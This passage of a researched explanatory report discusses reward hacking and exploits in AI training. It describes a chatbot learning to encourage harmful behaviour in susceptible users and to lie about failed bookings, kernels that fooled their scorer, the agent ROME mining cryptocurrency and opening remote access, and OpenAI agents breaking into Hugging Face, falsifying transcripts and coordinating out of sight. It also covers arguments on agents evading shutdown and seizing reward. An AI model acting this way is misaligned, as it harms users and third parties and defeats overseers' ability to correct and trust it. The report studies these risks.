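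All the users in their experiments were simulated. A language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process with new conversations. The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had already received safety training.

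In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. Most rated sensible advice highly, but some susceptible users preferred replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while continuing to give the others appropriate advice.

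Simple arithmetic explains why so few were enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains three points with a susceptible user and loses three with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, and a share f of users is susceptible, the average change from giving everyone harmful replies is

3f − 3(1 − f) = 6f − 3,

which is positive only when f is above one half. If it can tell them apart, it can give harmful replies to susceptible users alone and gain 3f, which is positive however small f is. A smaller group gives training fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive never reverses.

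The chatbot could identify susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the only sign of this was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this difference. When both groups began with identical messages and profiles, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

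Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the untrained version. In these tests, the chatbot answered quiz questions, commented on poems and arguments, and completed sentences. None of the tasks included a profile of a gullible person with a gambling problem, so a larger test of the same kind would have been no better at revealing the behaviour. Even a random sample of 50 real conversations would have a 36 percent chance of including no susceptible users.

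GPT-4o's flattery was easier to notice because so many users received it. If a chatbot misbehaves with only one user in fifty, the only people who see the problem may be those selected for being least likely to complain about it.

The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings but caused a new problem in one where the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot had learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying about this and instead nudged users away from booking.

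Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, because the users' standards mostly stay the same and the chatbot exploits them. Paid annotators are less exposed to such targeting, since a model usually knows nothing about who will judge it. The researchers acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic, and they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators makes misleading behaviour more plausible in general, but it didn't test whether a model would single out susceptible people.

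### What experiments on live platforms found

Real users sometimes engage with things they say they don't want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected two sets of posts from the feeds of each of 806 Twitter users: the top ten chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

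Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts the algorithm selected were also much angrier. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it raised engagement while selecting political posts that users, on reflection, liked less than those in the chronological feed.

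Milli and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) also re-ranked the posts by what each user said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side, but it had about as much hostility towards that side as before. What people say they want is therefore a useful independent measure of whether a feed satisfies them, but not of whether it is good for public debate. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* describes a related study of the same platform, now called X, in which the feed moved further from users' stated values as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour.

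These comparisons show a mismatch between engagement and preferences, but they don't show that the feed changed anyone. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether the feed changes its users. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

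Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They became more likely to follow conservative activists. Party allegiance, hostility between parties and wellbeing did not change detectably.

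Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had never switched. The algorithm had therefore altered the chronological feed, which researchers often use as a neutral baseline.

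This is good evidence that a live recommender can change its users and its own future data, but it doesn't establish user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. The experiment measured the effects of X's feed. It didn't test whether training favoured conservative posts because they made people easier to engage later.

### Was the preference changed or satisfied?

Suppose someone who never used to listen to jazz now plays it every day on a music service. The service may have helped them discover something they love, or it may have worn down their resistance by offering little else. Their listening record could look the same in both cases.

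A company could make two comparisons based on Carroll and colleagues' measures. It could ask people what they want before they use a recommender and judge later recommendations by their answers. It could also give a randomly chosen group random recommendations, to estimate how tastes change without the recommender's influence. A large gap on either comparison would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of manipulation. For example, the new jazz fan would show a gap on both, and the researchers don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed.

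Asking people whether they endorse the change on reflection adds information that neither comparison provides. The timing matters, because the system has already influenced anyone surveyed afterwards. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) notes that platforms' surveys typically reach only a small subset of users, and suggests predicting the answers of the rest. If a platform trained its system on those predictions, they could become another score for the system to exploit.

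Surveys can also lose the people whose answers matter. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) re-ranked social media feeds through a browser extension that 9,386 people kept active for at least a week, but only 3,739 of them completed the final survey. Ruling out a result produced by selection requires checking whether the dropout rate differed between versions of the feed, and the study found no sign that it did.

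Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition gives a different test, which is whether the system would recommend the same things if it couldn't influence users' tastes. Researchers can run this test in a simulator by removing the influence and retraining the system. They can't remove the influence on real users, so on a live platform they would have to rely on a model of how people change.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

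The simulations show that some training methods will exploit an opportunity to influence users if one exists. They give little evidence of how large that opportunity is in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their environment, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

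Several large studies of real users found little evidence that algorithms polarise people or trap them in filter bubbles. Gauthier and colleagues describe one in which academics worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably. The studies of filter bubbles looked at YouTube and Google's search engine.

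One possible explanation from the X experiment is that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, an outside expert warns against assuming that other social networks have the same effect.

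Average effects also reveal little about small groups. If a feed moved 2 percent of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. The X experiment's estimate for political attitudes had a margin of error of about 0.09, so it could not have detected such a change. Williams and colleagues' chatbot concentrated its harm in a group of that size, but nobody has shown that a live product does the same.

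## How are exploits noticed when software agents train with access to real computers and networks?

Cursor's Composer learned from the sessions of real programmers, but a software agent can affect the outside world during training even if it has no users. It runs commands, edits files and sometimes visits websites, usually on ordinary servers with ordinary operating systems. A simulated robot can't damage real objects, but any security hole a software agent finds in its training server is real, and other people may be running the same software.

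When software agents train with access to real computers and networks, often only the scoring program is specific to training. Exploits of that program can still fail when somebody runs the agent's work elsewhere.

### Speed-ups that disappeared on other people's machines

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU). GPUs do most of the calculation in training AI models, so faster kernels can save a lot of money. Language models proposed the kernels, and an evolutionary search selected among them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes Sakana's claim that some of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard library for training AI models.

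Other people could test the claim because Robert Lange and his colleagues at Sakana had released the best kernels and a dataset of all the kernels the system had found. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a news report, one user measured a threefold slowdown. If the kernel tested had been credited with a tenfold speed-up, its score was 30 times too high.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes Sakana's explanation that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The company apologised, tightened its tests and began revising its paper.

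Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common cheat of this type. The kernel does no work, so it runs very fast, and the scoring program reads a correct answer that an earlier calculation left in the same part of memory. The cheat is environment-bound even though it runs on a real GPU, because it works only if the scoring program leaves the answer in memory.

Sakana could have caught the problem before the announcement. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results. Simple arithmetic can also rule out some claims, as it could for Feldt's aircraft. For example, adding two lists of a billion numbers, at four bytes each, means reading 8 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second needs at least

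8 GB / (2,000 GB/s) = 4 milliseconds,

however clever the kernel is. A recorded time of 0.1 milliseconds would prove that the kernel hadn't read all its input.

Other cheats in kernel writing would still work on a different machine. Some of the kernels described in *KernelBench v0.1* call an existing library instead of doing the computation themselves. *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, reports that the model sometimes copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. A copy gives the right answers on any machine, so checking its output doesn't reveal the cheat. The researchers had to study the model's failures and add strict rules to reject such code.

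Researchers can also run the outsiders' test themselves. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts to speed up kernels and other code, and holds out a set of realistic tasks to check whether the improvements are genuine.

### Firewall alerts during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work. None of ROME's scores looked wrong during this training, which took place on servers in Alibaba's cloud, in sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach).

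The cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside break-in, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs.

The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. A match like this can be strong evidence. If such episodes took up 30 percent of the time, ten unrelated alerts would all fall within them only about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). The researchers then confirmed the cause from the model's logs, which showed the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic.

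ROME had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency. Its instructions didn't mention either action, and its tasks didn't require them. *Let It Flow* calls them side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning.

Nothing in this account suggests that mining raised ROME's score, so it may not count as an exploit. Mining that doesn't affect the score is also harder to notice. If an agent repairs a program correctly and mines cryptocurrency on the side, its score will be high and would stay high on another server, and the repaired program would pass an independent check. To detect the mining, somebody has to measure what else the agent did with the computer.

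The team had prepared for more familiar problems. When building training tasks, it searched for solutions that pass the tests without achieving the real aim, and experts inspected samples of the agent's work. But the team first noticed the mining through the firewall, not the training curves. The researchers later built tasks designed to draw an agent into unsafe actions, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour for further training.

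Moving ROME to a customer's server would probably not have stopped the mining, since that server would have real processors too.

### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an evaluation. OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, with some safeguards switched off, and wasn't training them on the results. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

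The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared server. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

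The agents obtained a limited amount of internal data, four private collections of code and credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. They also used other people's accounts. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) identifies one of the account holders as a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

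This second explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents had little use for answers they could already generate. If it is right, the agents were trying to defeat a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up, so the scorer would have accepted their flags.

The investigation was limited because its members spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope, and relied heavily on AI models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, who led the earlier work on recommenders that change their readers, said that such investigators depend on the company's goodwill for access.

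The transcripts may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of them, apparently as small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to prefer records that an agent can't access.

On its own, testing the same models in OpenAI's products might have falsely suggested that their attacks on systems outside the task were a harmless peculiarity of the test environment. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to make such attacks could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level. But the original test environment had a route to other people's computers, so the behaviour did real damage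 without reaching a product.

### Who noticed the break-in

Hugging Face noticed first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company uses a language model to separate important security signals from daily noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were.

Hugging Face then reconstructed what the agents had done, recovering about 17,600 actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It took the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside server and compared them with its own records. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it used an openly available model on its own computers.

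OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and three security alerts followed.

| Date | Alert at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
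| 5 July | Failure of the shared server, which agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | Staff investigated and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The first two alerts came before the break-in and led staff to the right evaluation, but the response failed. In its report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for security incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have led to faster action.

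The third alert came from another evaluation run, in which a different research model was attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the earlier agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its break-in. That match connected the two investigations.

By then the attack had been over for a week. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already called the FBI. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

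### How much depended on luck

The Sakana case depended least on luck. People tend to check a claim as large as a hundredfold speed-up, and the company had published everything they needed to do so. Outsiders found the flaw within days, but they could not have looked for it if Sakana had kept the kernels private.

The ROME team relied more on chance. Alibaba's firewall was meant to protect a network, not to supervise training. Criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, so security software looks for mining traffic, and the firewall could flag it. An agent that used the same processors for something less recognisable, and sent nothing over the network, might have gone unnoticed.

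Hugging Face's discovery depended a good deal on its automated monitoring, specialist staff and means to run a large AI model of its own. A smaller victim may see the damage without understanding it. Nolan describes how OpenAI agents also used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German website about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits over about two months.

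The software blogger Simon Willison gives a timeline of the case. The edits began on 24 May, and a moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents came back, and activity stopped abruptly on 22 June. The public learned of it only in September, after independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective examined the edits. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which made the source much easier to guess. Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders then found 12 more affected websites.

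In the Hugging Face case, the separate run on 19 July was a fortunate coincidence for the investigators, but without it the discovery would probably still have happened, only later. Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's shared server in its own evidence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agents were so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

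The agents' mistake about the scorer mattered more. If they had submitted the flags they could generate, most of them would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, and nobody outside OpenAI would have been hurt. But the evaluation would have recorded successes that the agents hadn't earned. A sudden run of successes on the 198 unsolved tasks might have looked suspicious, as Feldt's perfect scores did, but false successes on the other 700 could easily have been mistaken for skill.

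Something similar had already happened in training. OpenAI's report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the library, copied the code exactly and received a positive reward. The copy would have worked on any computer, and the copying harmed nobody outside the company.

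OpenAI found this case only after the break-in, when it searched the records of past training runs, including the models' written reasoning. It found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common, and they too sometimes earned reward. OpenAI also traced the agents' habit of leaving messages for one another to training runs in May and June.

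Other developers have had similar incidents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. It's impossible to estimate from these cases how many exploits go unnoticed, because they are only the ones somebody detected or went looking for.

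## If a system is trained where it is used, does brittleness still matter?

Thompson's tone discriminator did slightly worse when he moved it to another part of the chip, but this would not have mattered if he had left it in place. The same is true of radio-frequency filters that their makers tune one by one. Making a system robust can also slow its training, as it did for robots that practised in front of different backgrounds. An engineer who insists on robustness may therefore be accepting slower training to protect against a move that nobody plans to make.

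If the search finds few new exploits, training in place can even leave a smaller share of exploits than training in a simulator and then testing transfer, as in the earlier worked example. Unplanned changes may not matter much either, because a system that keeps learning while people use it can adapt as conditions change.

### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Paul Christiano develops this argument in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about average results over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

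In this situation, developers can train on the decisions that actually come up, without anticipating difficult ones. When conditions change, the system may do badly until it is retrained on the new data, but this does little harm because each decision matters little. The main remaining problem is finding a score that rewards the right thing.

Suppose a robot fits wheels to 500 chairs a day and retrains every night, using a sensor that checks whether each wheel is attached. Somebody replaces a lamp, and the robot's success rate falls from 95 to 60 percent for a day, causing 175 extra failures. If this happens twice a year, the robot fails on 350 more chairs out of about 180,000, or 0.2 percent. Preparing it for every possible lamp might well cost more than those failures.

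Christiano also gives a formal version. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and behaves ideally at every later step. The system actually outputs yₜ, and an ideal system would output y*ₜ. Because Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes ideal behaviour from the next step on, it equals Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). The terms in between therefore cancel, and the total shortfall is

Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

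This turns a long-run shortfall into a sum of losses from single decisions, and training can reduce each loss if the score measures U.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from what it has done. Christiano's goal is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions within a constant multiple of

ρ k √T.

The worst possible shortfall is ρT. If the constant is 1 and k is 100, the limit equals this worst case after 10,000 decisions, so it rules nothing out. After a million decisions the limit is 10 percent of the worst case, and after 100 million it is 1 percent. In general, the limit becomes useful only after about k² decisions, so slow retraining weakens it badly.

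Mathematicians can prove limits like this for a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks if training can find a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one. He accepts that nobody can calculate U exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their own training or seize control from people before retraining corrects them.

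He warns that low-stakes situations may still be unsafe. Even in a world where every large change took thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people didn't understand what each step did.

### Rewards from what happens afterwards

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) presents learning in the world as the main route to more capable AI. David Silver worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a well-known textbook on reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

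Silver and Sutton criticise the usual practice of having people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, such as rating a cake recipe after only reading it. They use the term "grounded reward" for a signal that comes from the result, such as a report from someone who ate the cake on whether it tasted good. Their main concern is capability, because an agent can't discover a better method if its judges don't recognise the method as better.

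Grounded rewards should also eliminate some exploits. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, many of the programs' faults would have lowered the score if it had depended on months of real use instead of two simple tests.

Mathematics is one field where the score is unusually good. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step. The same checker can judge its proofs during training and in use, and a correct proof is what mathematicians want. Unless the checker has bugs or the problem was badly translated, it's hard to see what a transfer test would add.

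Everyday goals need a less direct score. Silver and Sutton suggest that if a user asks to get fitter, a separate neural network could choose a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. That choice would then be adjusted over time using the user's reported satisfaction.

They claim three safety benefits for agents that learn this way. First, the agents can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and can respond when people become distressed. Second, people can correct a bad reward gradually, for instance by changing it when they first become concerned that a system is making too many paperclips. Third, physical experience takes time, so having to wait for results, such as those of drug trials, may slow any rapid self-improvement.

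Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents run for a long time, and that correcting rewards by trial and error doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Training can strengthen an exploit

Continued training corrects a failure only if the failure lowers the measured score. Suppose a system succeeds honestly in 60 percent of attempts, plainly fails in 35 percent and uses a real-affordance exploit in the other 5 percent. An honest success scores 1, a plain failure scores 0, and the exploit scores 1.1 because it looks slightly better than an honest success. Each update multiplies each behaviour's share by e^(its score), then rescales the shares to total 100 percent.

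| Updates (invented example) | Honest success | Plain failure | Exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.3% | 12% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 50 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 1.09 |

Over the first five updates, the exploit becomes more than twice as common. Honest successes also become more common and plain failures almost disappear, which appears to support the low-stakes argument. The exploit eventually replaces the honest method, and the average score rises throughout. With a new version every five hours, all 50 updates would take about ten days.

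People can correct a fitness agent that makes them miserable, but they may not notice when one gives them convincing false information about their health. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton, who rely on people to notice when a reward is going wrong, and for Cursor's argument that users' objections expose cheating. It doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument assumes that developers have found a good score.

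### Damage before the next update

Low stakes also require that little can go wrong before the next update. Suppose a new version of a coding assistant deletes an important file in one session out of a thousand, and its developers retrain it after five hours. At 100,000 sessions an hour, it will have deleted 500 files by then.

If every user has a backup, losing files is a nuisance and the low-stakes argument holds. If the files are irreplaceable, retraining prevents further losses but doesn't recover them. The same assistant can therefore be low-stakes for one customer and high-stakes for another. Developers can lower the stakes without improving the model, by limiting what the assistant can delete or by keeping copies.

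Learning by trial and error adds a difficulty, because a system has to try an action to learn its consequences. Christiano's formal argument assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore. Random action is acceptable when a robot is choosing how to grip a wheel, but not when an agent is choosing whether to publish a customer's password.

Even if OpenAI's agents had been learning while they attacked Hugging Face, an update the next day would have come too late to keep the company's credentials secret.

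### When a stable condition changes

Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron, and circuits at NASA failed when somebody repaired a faulty wire. Both dependencies were found in a laboratory, but a similar one in a product could stay hidden for years.

If a condition has a 1 percent chance of changing each month, the chance that it changes within five years is

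1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

The number of systems that share the condition also matters. Suppose a company sells 1,000 robots, and each condition they depend on has a 1 percent chance of changing in the first month. If each robot depends on the lamp above it, about ten will fail that month, and the company will learn of the problem while nearly all the others still work. If they all depend on the image format used by one camera supplier, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails that month, but when the supplier changes the format, all 1,000 fail on the same day without early warning. The average number of failures in the first month is the same in both cases.

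Retraining can shorten such a breakdown if the system is still learning. If a language model doesn't learn in use, its developers may not correct a failure until they release a new version, which makes k very large in Christiano's formula.

The change may also make the score inaccurate. If somebody knocks the camera used to judge a robot's work, the classifier may start to reward failed attempts. Each night's training will then make the robot worse while its score improves, whereas a robot that had stopped learning would have kept its skill.

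A system can also lose old abilities when it adapts to new conditions, as Stoica's circuits did. A system that adapts to each season in turn could lose what it learned in spring before the next spring arrives.

A language model's behavior can depend on its beliefs about how people grade it, even if nothing else changes. In one test on o3, Højmark and colleagues used a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. One copy of the model had learned from invented documents that the grader valued completing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and another copy had learned the reverse.

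| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked honest if it believed that honesty earned reward. A company using such a model could see the model's behavior change suddenly if its beliefs about its grader changed, even if it was doing the same work on the same computers. These versions had no safety training, and the tendency to side with the grader grew on only some of the tests, so the result may not apply to finished products.

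Højmark and colleagues accept that more training usually helps when a model is wrong about what its grader rewards. But a model that predicts the grader correctly earns a high reward, so training does not penalise it.

### Could an agent learn to avoid correction?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement learning agents, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that future AI will depend heavily on this kind of learning but thinks their plan for steering it would fail.

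Some of his objections concern the rewards themselves. A fitness agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. This exploit would work in any home, though the owner would probably notice the tracker was missing. If the owner's satisfaction is part of the reward, a more capable agent could earn more by pressuring or manipulating the owner into reporting satisfaction.

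Silver and Sutton propose using people's feedback to choose among many possible rewards. Byrnes replies that this flexibility doesn't help if every available reward would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. He gives examples of how an agent could exploit particular rewards, and challenges anyone to write down one for which he can't find an exploit. That puts the burden on designers to produce a safe reward, but it doesn't prove that none exists. He thinks one probably does, and is looking for it himself.

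His more basic objection is to correcting agents after they misbehave. Developers currently train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that is good enough at planning would treat being switched off as one more obstacle. It might behave well while people were watching and copy itself to another computer before they realised anything was wrong, and by then it would be too late to retrain the original.

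He adds that earlier warning signs might not help, because developers would train them away and believe they had solved the problem.

Byrnes limits this argument to future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Current language models first learn to imitate human text, and he considers this some reason to believe their apparent kindness is real. In a comment below his article, he predicted that AI companies would soon fix, without new ideas, the lying and cheating seen in o3. Results since then are mixed. The best models now rarely cheat in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than a year after his prediction.

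### Taking control of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue formally for a similar conclusion, using an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes.

A cleaning robot might receive a reward whenever its owner sees a clean floor and presses a button. The robot could conclude that clean floors produce reward, or that button presses do. Every reward so far fits both explanations. If the robot presses the button itself while the floor is dirty, the reward still arrives, which rules out the first explanation. No observation can rule out the second, because the reward always follows the button.

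Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Let q be the probability it gives to the second explanation, g the extra reward per step from controlling the button, H the number of steps that it cares about, and c the cost of trying. The experiment pays if

q g H > c.

If q is 1 percent and g is 0.1, the expected gain is 1,000 points with a million steps ahead and 0.01 points with ten. An agent that plans over a long period therefore has a much stronger reason to experiment with its reward, and then to keep control of it. People might try to take the button back, so the agent would also have a reason to stop them, which could be catastrophic if it were capable enough.

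The full argument depends on six assumptions, each of which could fail.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | It may act on learned habits without asking what causes reward |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | Designers may keep it close to human behaviour or make it very cautious |
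| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that the reward signal is the goal | If it has seen only chess positions, winning at chess may be a much simpler explanation |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | It may plan only a short way ahead, or have stopped learning |
| It can probably achieve anything that nobody has an argument to rule out, given enough possible actions | Physical barriers around the agent and its operator may provide such an argument |
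| It will probably beat a weaker opponent when winning is possible | Nobody may ever build or run an agent that is advanced enough |

The fourth assumption is directly relevant to training during use. An agent that has stopped learning gains nothing from an experiment, because it can't act on the result. Continued learning corrects ordinary mistakes, but it also gives an agent a reason to investigate its own reward. Stopping updates to a language model's weights wouldn't completely remove that reason, since the model can still use what it discovered earlier in the same task.

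The most disputed question is whether reinforcement learning produces agents that care about reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. A robot that has earned reward by cleaning may simply become better at cleaning, and have no reason to seize a reward button it has never pressed. Byrnes points out that people often refuse an addictive drug because they know it would be rewarding and don't want to become addicted.

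Defenders of the argument reply that some tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward. For example, an agent given 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to notice which actions raise the score and then do more of them. An agent trained on many such tasks would presumably learn to work out what earns reward in other settings too. But it could know that pressing the button brings reward and still prefer to clean.

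The o3 experiment supports part of this argument, since the model's beliefs about its grader could override what its developers wanted. But breaking a promise in order to satisfy a grader is much less extreme than seizing control of the grader and defending it against people, so the evidence supports the early assumptions in the table more than the last two.

### Which systems each argument fits

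The low-stakes argument holds for a filter tuned for its own circuit, a program that searches for formal proofs, a chair-fitting robot checked by a reliable sensor, and a tool that suggests edits a programmer can easily undo. In each case, the score is close to the intended outcome or mistakes are easy to reverse. Users would gain little from making these systems work elsewhere.

Training a system where it is used doesn't make brittleness harmless for a chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings, because training may reinforce flattery or convincing errors. The same is true of an agent that can spend money or enter other people's computers, unless somebody limits what it can do between updates. Brittleness also matters for a model that no longer learns, or for a thousand robots that all depend on the same hidden condition, because their surroundings can change even if nobody moves them.

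The arguments of Byrnes and of Cohen and colleagues are most persuasive for agents that plan far ahead and are capable enough to interfere with their own correction. Neither more frequent updates nor a reward based on real consequences would be enough for such an agent, because it could interfere with both.

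## What can expose an exploit when no transfer test is possible?

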